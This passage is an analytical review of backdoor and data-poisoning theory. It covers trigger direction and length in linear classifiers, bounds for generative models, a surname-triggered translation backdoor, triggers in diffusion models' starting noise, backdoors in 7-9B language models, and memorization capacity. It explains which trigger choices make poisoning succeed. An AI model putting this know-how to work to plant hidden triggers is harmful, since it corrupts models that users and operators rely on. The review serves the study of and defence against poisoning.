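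This evidence is weak. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a change look larger wherever the variance is low, so even a trigger that changed every dimension equally would produce the pattern. The comparison also does not relate the size of these changes to attack success rates, and the four attacks differ in many ways besides direction. A better test would vary only the trigger's direction and keep its type and length the same, as Flynn and colleagues did.

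### What a linear classifier learns

Wang and colleagues' bounds are loose because they apply to any learning algorithm. Flynn and colleagues fix the type of model and calculate its weights. They extend *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), in which Flynn and Granziol analysed regression on data that vary equally in all directions. The newer work allows any covariance and a wide range of loss functions.

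The two classes have labels +1 and −1 and Gaussian inputs with means μ and −μ. The attacker takes examples from class −1 only, adds the trigger and relabels them +1. The trigger is η = s·v, where s is its size and v is a unit vector giving its direction. The classifier computes a score w·x from the input x and a weight vector w, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Training chooses w to minimise the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)|w|², which keeps the weights small. Models of this kind are called regularised generalised linear models and include logistic regression.

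Classical statistics assumes many more examples than input coordinates. Flynn and colleagues instead let both grow together, with the ratio of coordinates to examples approaching a constant κ. This suits image data better. They trained on about 9,600 small colour photographs with 3,072 coordinates each, so κ was about 0.32.

Two numbers describe what the classifier learns. The trigger alignment h_v is the expected value of v·w, or how much the score rises per unit of trigger. The benign alignment h_μ is the expected value of μ·w, or how strongly the score responds to the real difference between the classes.

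For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues find both exactly in the limit of large data. If μ and v are perpendicular eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the trigger alignment is:

h_v = τρQs / (AB + τρPs²)

A = λ + τσ_μ² + τ|μ|²

B = λ + τσ_v²

P = A − τρ|μ|²

Q = A + τ(1 − 2ρ)|μ|²

Here σ_μ² and σ_v² are the variances of the inputs along the class mean and along the trigger. The factor τ lies between 0 and 1 and corrects for limited data. It is close to 1 when examples far outnumber coordinates, and it does not depend on s.

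The variance along the trigger appears only in B, which is in the denominator. At every trigger length, lower variance therefore gives a larger trigger alignment, so the attacker again does best with the lowest-variance direction. Unlike Wang and colleagues' result, this one concerns the learned weights themselves. But it assumes that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the class mean, which rules out cases like the horizontal trigger above. Flynn and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular.

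The trigger alignment has the length s in its numerator and s² in its denominator. As s grows, the alignment therefore rises, peaks at s = √(AB/τρP) and then falls towards zero.

The trigger alignment rises and then falls as the trigger gets longer. When the trigger is short, putting weight on it barely changes the scores of poisoned examples and adds noise to every other score. With a somewhat longer trigger, the same weight changes the poisoned scores more, so training puts more weight on it. Once the trigger is long, a small weight is enough to give poisoned examples the label +1, so training adds no more. The same happens with logistic loss, because its gradient is very small on examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence. With this loss, the trigger alignment shrinks at least as fast as (ln s)/s.

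### A least-squares example

A simple case shows the size of these effects. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, μ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the trigger, and ρ = 0.05. Suppose also that there are many more examples than coordinates and that regularisation is negligible, so τ = 1 and λ = 0.

If one multiplies each input by its label, clean examples from both classes cluster around μ, while poisoned examples cluster around s·v − μ. Squared loss tries to give all of them a score of 1. Setting the derivatives of the average loss to zero gives two equations:

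2h_μ − ρs·h_v = 1 − 2ρ

(1 + ρs²)h_v − ρs·h_μ = ρs

Their solution for ρ = 0.05 is:

h_v = 0.145s / (2 + 0.0975s²)

h_μ = (0.9 + 0.0475s²) / (2 + 0.0975s²)

The weight on the trigger rises from 0.069 at s = 1 to a peak of 0.164 near s = 4.5, then falls to 0.123 at s = 10. With fewer poisoned examples, the peak occurs at a larger s, about s = 10 when ρ = 1%.

To turn weights into success rates, let t be the length of the trigger at test time and σ_w the standard deviation of the score within a class. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, Flynn and colleagues' formulas are:

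clean accuracy = Φ(h_μ / σ_w)

attack success rate = Φ((t·h_v − h_μ) / σ_w)

The attack success rate here is the share of triggered class −1 inputs that the classifier labels +1. The classifier would mislabel about 16% of these inputs even without the trigger, because the classes overlap.

| Training length s | Trigger alignment h_v | Attack success, t = s | Attack success, t = 3 | Clean accuracy |
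|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 20% | 30% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 0.151 | 49% | 49% | 82.9% |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 71% | 52% | 82.7% |
| 10 | 0.123 | 94% | 41% | 83.4% |
| 20 | 0.071 | 97% | 29% | 83.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a longer trigger makes a better attack, while Flynn and colleagues conclude that beyond some point it makes a worse one. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the third and fourth columns show that the difference comes from the test trigger. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, as most backdoor evaluations do according to *Lilith* (2026). When s increases, the test trigger grows too, and its total effect on the score, s·h_v, keeps rising even after h_v has started to fall. Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed while the training trigger grows, so the attack success rate falls with h_v.

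The relevant comparison depends on what limits the attacker. Flynn and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can edit training images freely but can only use a sticker of limited size on a real stop sign. An attacker who can use the same long trigger in both settings has no reason to shorten it, at least in this model.

The example also connects the two accounts of direction. With negligible regularisation, the success rate for t = s depends only on s divided by the standard deviation along the trigger. If that standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, a trigger of length 1 would have the 94% success rate that the table gives for length 10. In a degenerate direction the ratio is infinite, so a trigger of any length succeeds about 98% of the time, the most this classifier can achieve with 5% of the data poisoned. This agrees with the idea behind Theorem 4.

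Regularisation, however, sets a practical minimum length for the trigger, even in a degenerate direction, where clean data do not vary. The classifier needs a very large weight to use a very short trigger, and the penalty discourages large weights. When λ is 0.01, a trigger of length 0.1 in a degenerate direction succeeds only about 20% of the time, barely more than with no trigger.

### Why clean accuracy can rise with a longer trigger

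When s is close to zero, poisoned examples look like ordinary members of class −1 with the wrong label, and this label noise pulls the weights away from the real difference between the classes. A longer trigger gives the classifier a separate way to fit the poisoned examples, so the pull weakens. In the example, h_μ rises from 0.45 at s = 0 towards 0.487 as s grows.

Flynn and colleagues prove that h_μ rises steadily for squared loss. For other losses such as logistic loss, they show that, with unlimited data, the weights approach those the classifier would learn without the poisoned examples. They also show that one step of training on the poisoned data, starting from those weights, lowers h_μ. These results are consistent with a steady rise but do not prove one.

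Doubling all the weights doubles h_μ but leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so a larger h_μ does not by itself mean higher accuracy. Flynn and colleagues explain the link between h_μ and accuracy through sampling noise. With limited data, the learned weights contain a random part that carries no information about the classes, and its contribution to the variance of the score grows with κ. This noise causes fewer errors when h_μ is larger. With unlimited data the noise disappears, so a larger h_μ no longer improves accuracy for this reason.

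They checked the size of the noise by solving their equations with the means and covariance of the airplane and automobile images in CIFAR-10. The direction of the class mean accounted for 79.9% of the score's variance, sampling noise for 19.7%, and the trigger for less than 0.5%, so they leave the trigger's contribution out of the argument. They also treat the noise as constant, although it depends on how well the classifier fits its training examples and so can change with s.

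In the least-squares example, the trigger's contribution is too large to ignore. The weight on the trigger adds irrelevant variation to the scores of clean inputs, so clean accuracy falls from 84.1% at s = 0 to 82.7% near s = 4.5, where the trigger accounts for about 11% of the variance in those scores. Accuracy then recovers. This example has no sampling noise. Clean accuracy therefore rises steadily only when sampling noise outweighs the trigger's effect, as it did in the image data.

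### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested their predictions on the same two CIFAR-10 classes, holding out about 2,400 images for testing. They poisoned 5% of the data by adding a two-by-two patch to the top left corner of airplane images and relabelling them as automobiles. They added the patch to the existing pixels instead of overwriting them, so the trigger was constant in the strict sense. They trained with 20 trigger lengths from 0 to 1.5 and tested with a length of 0.5, which changes each affected pixel value by about 14% of the brightness range. They repeated every run 25 times.

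With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with the length of the training trigger, while attack success peaked and then declined. The group also generated Gaussian data with the same means and covariance as the photographs, and the results for both kinds of data closely followed the theory's predicted curves. Since photographs are not Gaussian, this agreement suggests that their means and covariance contain most of what a linear classifier uses.

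The theory does not cover deep networks, but a ResNet-18 showed the same two patterns. To test the effect of direction, the group used 20 eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, from very low to very high variance, as triggers one at a time, with a length of 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack worked best along the low-variance directions. This is better evidence for the role of variance than the comparison of four attacks, because only the direction changed between runs. However, the experiment covers only two classes, one poisoning fraction and one trigger length.

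A deep network need not have the same reason for the peak as a linear classifier. The formula for the best poisoned predictor suggests another. Return to the earlier simulation, with a vertical trigger, σ² = 1/2 and ρ = 0.2, and consider a class-1 input that starts at its class mean and receives a test trigger of length t. The odds that the best predictor puts on the attacker's answer are:

π / (1 − π) = ρ / (1 − ρ) × exp(s(2t − s) / 2σ²)

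For a given test trigger length t, these odds are highest when the training trigger has the same length (s = t). With t = 2, the probability of the attacker's label is 0.93 if s = 2, 0.83 if s = 3, and 0.20 if s = 4. In the last case, the test input lies halfway between the clean and the poisoned training examples, so its position is not evidence for either label.

The two explanations differ on where the peak should be. A linear classifier extends what it learns along the whole direction of the trigger, so the best training length depends mainly on the data, the poisoning fraction and the regularisation. A flexible model that comes close to the best predictor should do best when the training trigger matches the test trigger, so the peak should move with the test trigger. Flynn and colleagues repeated both image experiments with several test lengths to check that the rise and fall did not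 depend on their chosen test length of 0.5, but they did not use these runs to distinguish between the two explanations.

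## Does the same theory cover generative models?

Wang and colleagues use one theorem to extend their theory from single labels to whole distributions of outputs. The theorem covers triggers that move inputs into regions where clean inputs never occur, and its proof is almost the same as the one for classifiers. They leave open what happens when clean and triggered inputs overlap.

### Comparing distributions of outputs

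To measure how far a model's output distribution f is from the right one g at an input x, Wang and colleagues compare the two output by output and average the results:

loss at x = ∫ ℓ(f(y | x), g(y | x)) ω(dy)

Here ℓ is a loss between two numbers, such as absolute error, and ω is a fixed distribution that weights each output y. Clean risk R_p is the average loss over clean inputs, with p(y | x) as the target. Backdoor risk R_q is the average loss over triggered inputs, with the attacker's distribution q(y | x) as the target. q may put all its probability on one sentence or spread it over many pictures.

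The loss does not account for how close a wrong output is to the right one. Suppose the right translation is certain and ω weights all sentences equally. A model that always gets one word wrong then has the same loss as a model that always produces the same line of gibberish. The theory also assumes that ℓ compares numbers between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities of words or of pictures with a finite set of pixel values. This assumption suits continuous outputs less well, because a probability density can exceed 1 and a distribution that puts all its probability on a single target picture has no density.

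### Theorem 5 and its proof

Theorem 5 extends Theorem 4 to generative models. A constant trigger of any nonzero length succeeds if it points in a degenerate direction. Success is defined as it is for classifiers.

The proof starts with clean risk. Let f be the trained model and m(y | x) the best predictor for the poisoned data. By the same condition on ℓ as for classifiers, with constant C and exponent a,

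ℓ(f(y | x), p(y | x)) ≤ ℓ(f(y | x), m(y | x)) + C·|m(y | x) − p(y | x)|ᵃ

Averaging over outputs, clean inputs and training sets splits the bound on clean risk into learning error and bias. The learning error is at most R_m/(1 − ρ), the same bound as for classifiers.

The bias vanishes because a trigger in a degenerate direction moves every input to where no clean input falls. At any clean input, q(x) is therefore zero, and

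m(y | x) = (1 − ρ) p(x, y) / ((1 − ρ) p(x)) = p(y | x)

At any triggered input, the clean terms vanish instead, which leaves m(y | x) = q(y | x). Repeating the argument for backdoor risk gives the pair of bounds:

R_p ≤ R_m / (1 − ρ)

R_q ≤ R_m / ρ

To finish the proof of Theorem 5, Wang and colleagues assume that R_m shrinks at the same rate as the clean-trained model's risk. The proof needs this assumption, but the theorem's statement omits it. The assumption is stronger for a generator than for a classifier. A classifier has to learn only one constant label for triggered inputs, whereas an attacker may want a generator to produce outputs that are much harder to learn than the clean ones. For example, if a model of handwritten digits must draw detailed faces when triggered, it may need far more data to learn the faces than the digits, and R_m may then shrink more slowly.

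The proof uses the trigger's direction only to show that clean and triggered inputs never coincide. The same argument therefore works for any trigger that keeps the two apart, including a word that never appears in clean text, even though inserting a word is not the same as adding a fixed vector.

### What happens when clean and triggered inputs overlap

Wang and colleagues give no generative version of their finite-sample bounds for overlapping inputs, or of their Gaussian results on the trigger's direction and length. An upper bound is not hard to derive for losses with a = 1. At a given x, the best poisoned predictor differs from the clean distribution by π(x) times the gap between the attacker's distribution and the clean one, and that gap averages at most 1 over ω. The bias is therefore at most CρW on clean inputs and C(1 − ρ)W on triggered ones, where

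W = ∫ p(x) q(x) / m(x) dx

The integral V for classifiers has an extra factor p(1 | x), because a clean input that already has the attacker's label loses nothing when the backdoor affects it. One can bound W as before, by splitting the inputs at a distance s/2 from the mean of all clean inputs, measured along the trigger. If T(r) is now the probability that a clean input lies at least r from that mean, the result is:

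R_p ≤ (R_m + C·T(s/2)) / (1 − ρ)

R_q ≤ (R_m + C·T(s/2)) / ρ

The bound for generative models has the same form as the bound for classifiers. If the inputs are Gaussian, it again favours low-variance directions, and a trigger length that grows like √(ln n) is again enough.

A lower bound would take more work, because overlap increases risk only where the attacker's outputs differ from the clean ones. An attacker who wants a model to mention a product in 10% of answers instead of 5% hardly changes the output distribution, so even complete overlap would leave both risks small. The lower bound would need a term for the distance between the clean and the attacker's output distributions. In the results for classifiers, the only such term is p(1 | x).

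A tail probability also has no clear meaning for text. Even if x stands for a network's internal features, training changes those features, so the distance between clean and triggered inputs depends partly on what the network has learned.

More recent theory still mostly covers simpler models, such as the linear classifiers that Flynn and colleagues analyse. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, which says the mathematical foundations are lacking "even for basic models", includes regression with several outputs. Such a model outputs a vector, as an image generator does, but it predicts an average output instead of a distribution of outputs.

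### The two experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the extension on an image generator and a translation model. The image generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to make a picture. Given a digit's label, it drew a matching MNIST-style digit. The group added an eleventh label, "10", and paired it with pictures of the digit 7 that had a square patch in the lower right corner.

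After training, the model generated sevens with the patch when given the label "10". The mean squared error between these images and their intended targets was below 0.01, as was the error between the images generated for ordinary labels and clean training images. The group took both measurements as evidence of success.

The new label makes the test easy. If we write each label as a row of zeros with a single one, the eleventh position is always zero in clean data, so clean and triggered inputs cannot overlap. The trigger also never appears alongside an ordinary request, because the attacker replaces the label instead of adding to it. In effect, the model learned one more class, just as it would have from harmless extra pictures. A harder test would keep the label "3", add a trigger to it, and check whether the model still draws a three.

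The error measure is also hard to interpret. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) used it for attacks with a single target picture, where it measures how closely the model reproduces that picture. Here the target was a whole class of handwritten sevens. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 over 784 pixels is equivalent to fewer than eight pixels changing from black to white, and two separately written sevens usually differ by much more. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they paired generated pictures with targets. If they used the closest match, a low error could mean that the model had copied its training images, whereas Theorem 5 is about learning their distribution.

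The translation experiment used a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The trigger was the word "Brunson", and the attacker wanted it to make a chosen word appear in the translation. The chosen word appeared in more than 96% of the translations of triggered sentences. The BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, fell by only 0.3%.

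This attack is more realistic than the new label, because the trigger is part of an ordinary sentence and the model still has to translate the rest. But a rare surname is almost as well separated from clean data as a new label. If the surname never occurs in clean sentences, its presence shows that an example is poisoned. The success rate counts any translation that contains the chosen word, so it does not test the rest of the output. The group also presents BLEU as a measure of the quality of backdoored sentences, so the effect on clean translations is uncertain.

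Both results agree with Theorem 5, but neither could easily have contradicted it. Wang and colleagues don't report the poisoning fraction for either experiment, so readers can't check the factor 1/ρ in the bound on backdoor risk. They describe the translation test as an experiment on large language models, although a network trained for one translation task is not a general-purpose language model.

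### Choosing a label and sampling an output

When clean and triggered inputs overlap, a generator can behave very differently from a classifier with the same training inputs. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, and nothing else in the text separates the two groups. Then a document containing the word is poisoned with probability π = 250/1,250 = 0.2.

Suppose a classifier has two labels, and clean documents with this word always have label 1. The best predictor for the poisoned data gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, so a classifier that picks the more likely label never switches to the attacker's. The attack fails, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean documents.

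A generator that has learned the same distribution and samples from it produces the attacker's text about 20% of the time. Someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. Clean prompts that contain the trigger word produce the attacker's text at the same rate, because the model cannot distinguish them from triggered prompts.

Many systems do not sample directly from the learned distribution. Some always choose the most likely output. Others use a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to a power and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours the more likely outputs. The next table shows how often the attacker's text appears if all clean continuations are equally likely and differ from it.

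| Number of clean continuations | Probability of each in the poisoned data | Attacker's text, direct sampling | Attacker's text, temperature 0.5 | Attacker's text, likeliest output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 6% | never |
| 2 | 0.40 | 20% | 11% | never |
| 8 | 0.10 | 20% | 33% | always |
| 80 | 0.01 | 20% | 83% | always |

The attacker's text can become the most likely single output because it is always the same, while the remaining 80% is split among different clean continuations. If the most common clean continuation follows the word in a share c of clean documents, the attacker needs more than 1,000c poisoned documents to overtake it. With c = 15%, 151 are enough, compared with more than 1,000 if every clean document continues the same way. The same poisoning can therefore leave the most likely answer to a factual question unchanged but make the attacker's text the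 most likely response to an open-ended request.

Language models usually choose one word, or part of a word, at a time, so the variety has to appear early. Suppose that half of the clean continuations begin with "The" and the attacker's text begins with a different word. "The" then has a probability of 40%, and the attacker's first word has 20%. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "The" and never reaches the attacker's text, however varied the rest of the clean continuations are.

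When a model samples its output, the first word often determines whether the rest follows the attacker's text or a clean continuation. If the attacker's first word begins only 1% of clean continuations, producing it raises the probability that the text belongs to a poisoned document from 20% to 96%. The model will then usually finish the attacker's text instead of mixing it with clean text.

A regression model trained with squared error predicts a single average. If the same data had pictures in place of text, the model would produce the average clean picture with the attacker's picture overlaid at 20% strength. A diffusion model also learns averages of this kind at each step, but it recovers separate pictures by removing noise gradually. As the picture becomes clearer, the evidence increasingly favours either the clean pictures or the attacker's.

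### Triggers that training cannot find

Theorem 5 removes the bias by separating clean and triggered inputs, and then relies on the learner to find the difference. Experiments on larger language models show that the learner can fail to find it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give one fixed reply whenever an input met a hidden condition. Only an exact copy of the reply counted, so each generator was in effect scored as a yes-or-no classifier.

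Kaneko compared two hidden conditions that had the same mathematical form and each depended on a secret key. When the key picked out a single position in the input, the models learned the backdoor. When the key was fully random, finding it meant solving the learning with rounding problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, and the attack's success rate stayed at chance level.

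In both cases, every input either meets the condition or does not, so clean and triggered inputs never coincide and the best predictor for the poisoned data makes no mistakes. The bias is zero, as in Theorem 5, but with the random key the learning error does not fall. This does not contradict the theorem, because these conditions are not constant triggers. It does show how much the argument depends on the assumption about R_m once it extends beyond a simple shift of the input.

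Kaneko also proves a limit on which trigger rules poisoning can install. Suppose the attacker's rule affects the model only through the labels of training examples, and these examples come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Then one can predict whether an input is triggered by training the model and checking whether it gives the attacker's reply. If the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggered inputs and responds wrongly to at most a fraction ε₀ of the others, the predictions have the same error bounds. A training procedure that installs a backdoor therefore also learns the trigger rule, so this kind of poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

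The same argument shows that a defender can recover the rule by repeating the training with as many labelled examples as the attacker used. It does not cover how the defender would get examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest part in practice.

Random sampling does not change this argument, because Kaneko assumes that a defender with full access to the model can observe or reproduce the random numbers. But it affects what counts as a backdoor. Kaneko's formal definition of a secret backdoor requires error rates below one half, so a trigger that works 20% of the time would not qualify, although an attacker who can repeat the request ten times may still find it useful.

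### Triggers in a diffusion model's starting noise

Some attacks on diffusion models put the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts. To train an ordinary diffusion model, one takes a picture y and adds noise to it:

z = √α · y + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, and α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps. The network learns to predict ε from z and the step number. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and gradually removes it using these predictions.

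In Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion attack, the model generates ordinary pictures from ordinary starting noise. Adding a trigger η to the noise moves its mean from 0 to η and makes the model generate the attacker's target picture. In an example with photographs of faces, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a picture of a cat.

The group took a model already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 50 more epochs, or passes through the data. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough for most combinations of trigger and target, and 20% was enough for the higher-resolution face model. They judged ordinary pictures by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. This score often improved when they poisoned less than 30% of the CIFAR-10 data, but the extra training may explain the improvement, because they compared the backdoored models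 with the original pre-trained one.

Theorem 5 does not apply to these triggers because clean inputs do not stay fixed in any direction. The starting noise has the same variance in every direction, and the noisy training pictures also vary in every direction because each contains some Gaussian noise.

The overlap can still be tiny. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to each of the three colour values in an eight-by-eight patch. Each value moves by only one standard deviation of the noise, but there are 192 of them, so the trigger's length s is √192, or about 13.9. For a starting point x, the odds that it contains the trigger are:

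π(x) / (1 − π(x)) = ρ / (1 − ρ) × exp(η·x − s²/2)

The exponent is typically about 96 for triggered noise and −96 for clean noise. At ρ = 5%, the odds at the centre of the triggered noise favour the attacker once the length s exceeds 2.4, and here it is 13.9. In the upper bound above for overlapping inputs, T(s/2) is about 4 in a trillion. So a trigger that is hard to see in any one pixel can be unmistakable across the whole patch, even without a degenerate direction.

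This calculation treats generation as a single draw from the best predictor for poisoned pairs of starting noise and finished picture. In practice the network works step by step, and the trigger's strength changes along the way. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes three such attacks with a common formula, which has separate schedules for the amounts of trigger and noise. In BadDiffusion, the trigger's length divided by the standard deviation of the noise is

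s · √((1 − √α) / (1 + √α))

This ratio is close to s at the start of generation, when α is near 0. It falls to 0.41s at α = 0.5 and to 0.16s at α = 0.9. The trigger therefore matters most at the beginning. It matters less later because the partly cleaned image already shows the attacker's picture.

Noise triggers also require a stronger attacker than Wang and colleagues assume. Someone who only supplies training pictures cannot place a trigger in the noise, because the training program draws the noise. Chou and colleagues change both the noising process and the value the network must predict on poisoned examples. *TERD* (2024), a paper on defending diffusion models, notes that the attackers in the work it compares can access the training process.

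Whether a backdoor works also depends on the sampling program. Chou and colleagues limited the network's running estimate of the finished picture to the valid pixel range at every step. This stopped the backdoor from working without changing the weights, and ordinary pictures stayed about as good. A theory of these attacks therefore has to cover how the program generates pictures as well as what the network learns.

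TrojDiff, a related attack from 2023, tests the idea that better separation makes a better backdoor. One version replaces the usual noise ε with (1 − γ)η + γε, with γ between 0 and 1. As γ falls, the centre of the triggered noise moves further from the clean noise and its spread narrows, so the attack should keep improving if the idea is right. But *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (Deng, Ye and Guo, 2026) reports that TrojDiff's developers found intermediate values worked best. At low values, traces of the trigger could remain in the pictures, which the developers attributed to a lack of randomness for learning. Separation is evidently not enough when the model also has to turn the triggered noise into a good picture.

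Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that diffusion models learn patterns in noise. They replaced the training pictures with random values, so that only the noise could contain a pattern, and produced the noise with number generators whose successive values were related. Models trained on this patterned noise predicted it better than is possible for independent noise. Tested on independent noise, they did worse than models trained on independent noise. Shuffling the patterned values removed most of the advantage, so the models had learned from the order of the values, not just how often each occurred.

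These experiments used small models and one kind of noise at a time. They show that a network can learn a regularity in its noise, which a noise trigger requires. They do not test whether it can keep clean and triggered behaviour separate when both occur in training.

The original theory fits better when a diffusion model takes a picture as input, for example to repair or restyle it. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) describes backdoors in such models, where the attacker adds a fixed pattern to the input picture and pairs it with a chosen output. The training loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on clean pairs plus ρ times the loss on triggered pairs, which is the expected loss under the poisoned distribution m. If the input pictures always have a black corner, a faint patch there lies in a degenerate direction. Theorem 5 then applies, provided the model can learn the attacker's outputs as quickly as the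 theorem assumes.

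## What spare capacity does a model need to learn a backdoor?

A learner can come close to the best predictor for poisoned data only if its class of models contains a close match. Wang and colleagues assume the class contains one, since their bounds take the learning error as given. Manoj and Blum ask what a class of classifiers must be able to represent to fit a backdoor along with the clean task. They define memorization capacity, which measures how much more the class can fit while still fitting the clean data.

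### Patches and successful attacks

The setting has two labels, +1 and −1, and one classifier in the learner's class labels every clean input correctly. Each label belongs to at least 2% of clean inputs. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, meaning it picks from this class a classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

Manoj and Blum call a trigger a patch function. Most of their results require only that it leave the true label of a clean input unchanged with probability 1. For a linear rule, the margin M is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest clean input. Any shift shorter than M meets this requirement, although it could change the true label of an input right beside the boundary, where there are no clean inputs.

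The attacker patches random inputs that have one label, switches them to the other label and adds them to the clean training set. The attack succeeds if some classifier in the learner's hypothesis class fits all the training data without error, and the classifier the learner ends up with gives the attacker's label to nearly all new patched inputs. Both must hold with high probability, however many clean examples the learner collects.

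### VC dimension and memorization capacity

The standard measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. In the plane, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin can produce all four labellings of two suitably placed points, but never all eight labellings of three, so their VC dimension is 2. In d dimensions, their VC dimension is d. The number of examples needed to guarantee accurate learning grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

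Memorization capacity counts only the flexibility a class of classifiers has left over after fitting the clean task, whereas VC dimension also includes the flexibility that task uses. Memorization capacity is the largest number N of disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs that the class can label freely. This means that for each of the 2ᴺ ways to give every set a single label, some classifier in the class produces those labels and still agrees with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. Clean inputs almost never fall in these sets, because otherwise one of the two labels would cause errors on clean data.

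Memorization capacity cannot exceed VC dimension, because one point from each of the N sets gives N points that the class can label in every way. The two are equal for the linear classifiers above if all clean data sit at the origin, where the clean task uses none of the capacity. To analyse attacks, Manoj and Blum count only sets formed by applying a patch to every member of the non-target class.

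### A backdoor along an unused axis

Suppose clean inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with x₂ always zero. In class +1, x₁ lies between 1 and 3, and in class −1 it lies between −3 and −1. The learner predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any classifier with w₁ > 0 classifies all clean data correctly, whatever the value of w₂.

The attacker adds η = (0, 1) to inputs from class −1 and relabels them +1. With weights (1, 4), even the hardest triggered input, (−3, 1), scores 1 and is labeled +1, while the clean input (−2, 0) still scores −2. With weights (1, 0), all triggered inputs keep their true label. The hypothesis class can therefore give the triggered inputs either label without misclassifying any clean input, so its memorization capacity is at least 1.

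The capacity is exactly 1. When w₁ is positive, the labels depend only on the ratio w₂/w₁, and as this ratio rises, any given input changes its label at most once. Two inputs can therefore receive at most three of their four possible labellings. The class has a VC dimension of 2, and the clean task uses one, leaving one for the backdoor.

Manoj and Blum's Corollary 4 covers the general case, in which the clean data lie in a subspace of d₀ dimensions and the classifier has d dimensions. Any trigger perpendicular to that subspace then gives a successful attack, and the capacity is at least d − d₀. The perpendicular directions are degenerate as Wang and colleagues define the term.

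A model can still learn a backdoor if clean data varies a little in the trigger's direction, provided the trigger is long enough. In the example, let x₂ range from −v to v and let the trigger be (0, s). The ratio w₂/w₁ must be below 1/v to classify all clean data correctly and above 3/(s − v) to flip every triggered input. Some ratio meets both conditions whenever s is greater than 4v.

By Theorem 5, an attacker who does not know which directions the clean data leave unused can choose a direction at random if the dimension d is high enough. A random vector of length 1 has a component of length about √(d₀/d) inside the data's d₀-dimensional subspace. With d₀ = 20 and d = 2,000, that is about 0.1. If the margin is larger than this component, the trigger leaves the true labels unchanged. Manoj and Blum require d to be at least of order d₀ log(d₀/δ)/M², where δ is the permitted probability of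 failure. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) improves this to (d₀ + log(1/δ))/M².

The high dimension matters here only for preserving the true labels. The classifier can fit the backdoor if the trigger has some component outside the subspace, and a random vector almost surely has one whenever d exceeds d₀. If that component is small, the classifier can compensate with a large weight. Memorization capacity does not depend on the size of the weights, so it does not reflect the minimum trigger length that regularisation imposes in practice.

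### Why an attack needs non-zero capacity

By Theorem 9, a successful attack exists if the capacity is at least 1 for the sets that patches can reach. By definition, some classifier then fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly, so empirical risk minimisation must return a classifier with no training errors, though not necessarily the same one. The poisoned examples are a random sample of patched inputs, so with enough of them, VC theory guarantees that a classifier with no errors on the sample makes few on new patched inputs. The same argument applies to clean inputs. A capacity of N lets the attacker install N backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

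Conversely, no attack can succeed when the capacity is zero (Theorem 10). Suppose one did. If patched inputs coincided with clean ones with positive probability, the backdoored classifier would mislabel many of those clean inputs, and its clean error could not approach zero as clean data accumulated. The patched inputs must therefore lie where clean data almost never fall. The true rule and the backdoored classifier label these inputs differently, so the class can produce both labels there, and its capacity is at least 1.

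The published proof has a small gap at this last step. The definition of capacity requires a classifier that agrees with the true rule with probability exactly 1, but a successful attack guarantees only classifiers with arbitrarily small clean error. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label +1 above one half, and the patch moves every input labelled +1 to 0.75. Let the available classifiers be the true rule and all rules that differ from it only by giving the label −1 to a short interval centred on 0.75. Every such interval contains some clean inputs, so the capacity for this patch is zero. But a finite clean sample almost surely leaves some space around 0.75, and a short enough interval fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the attack succeeds for every sample size. A definition that allowed arbitrarily small clean error would cover this case.

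### A problem with no room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum also describe a linear problem whose capacity is zero. The clean data fill a convex region of full dimension, with some probability in every small ball, and the learner again uses boundaries through the origin. In the plane, the region could be a disc centred on the origin, with a vertical line separating the classes. Any other line through the origin crosses the true boundary and leaves two wedges in which the two classifiers disagree. Each wedge has some area, so clean data fall in it with positive probability. Only the true line gets all clean data right, which leaves no freedom to give triggered inputs another label. (Manoj and Blum exclude points exactly on the boundary, where the label would be a matter of convention.)

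Unlike the example with two separate classes, the disc has clean data right up to the boundary. When there is a gap between the classes, a model can learn a backdoor by tilting the boundary within that gap, even if the clean data vary in every direction.

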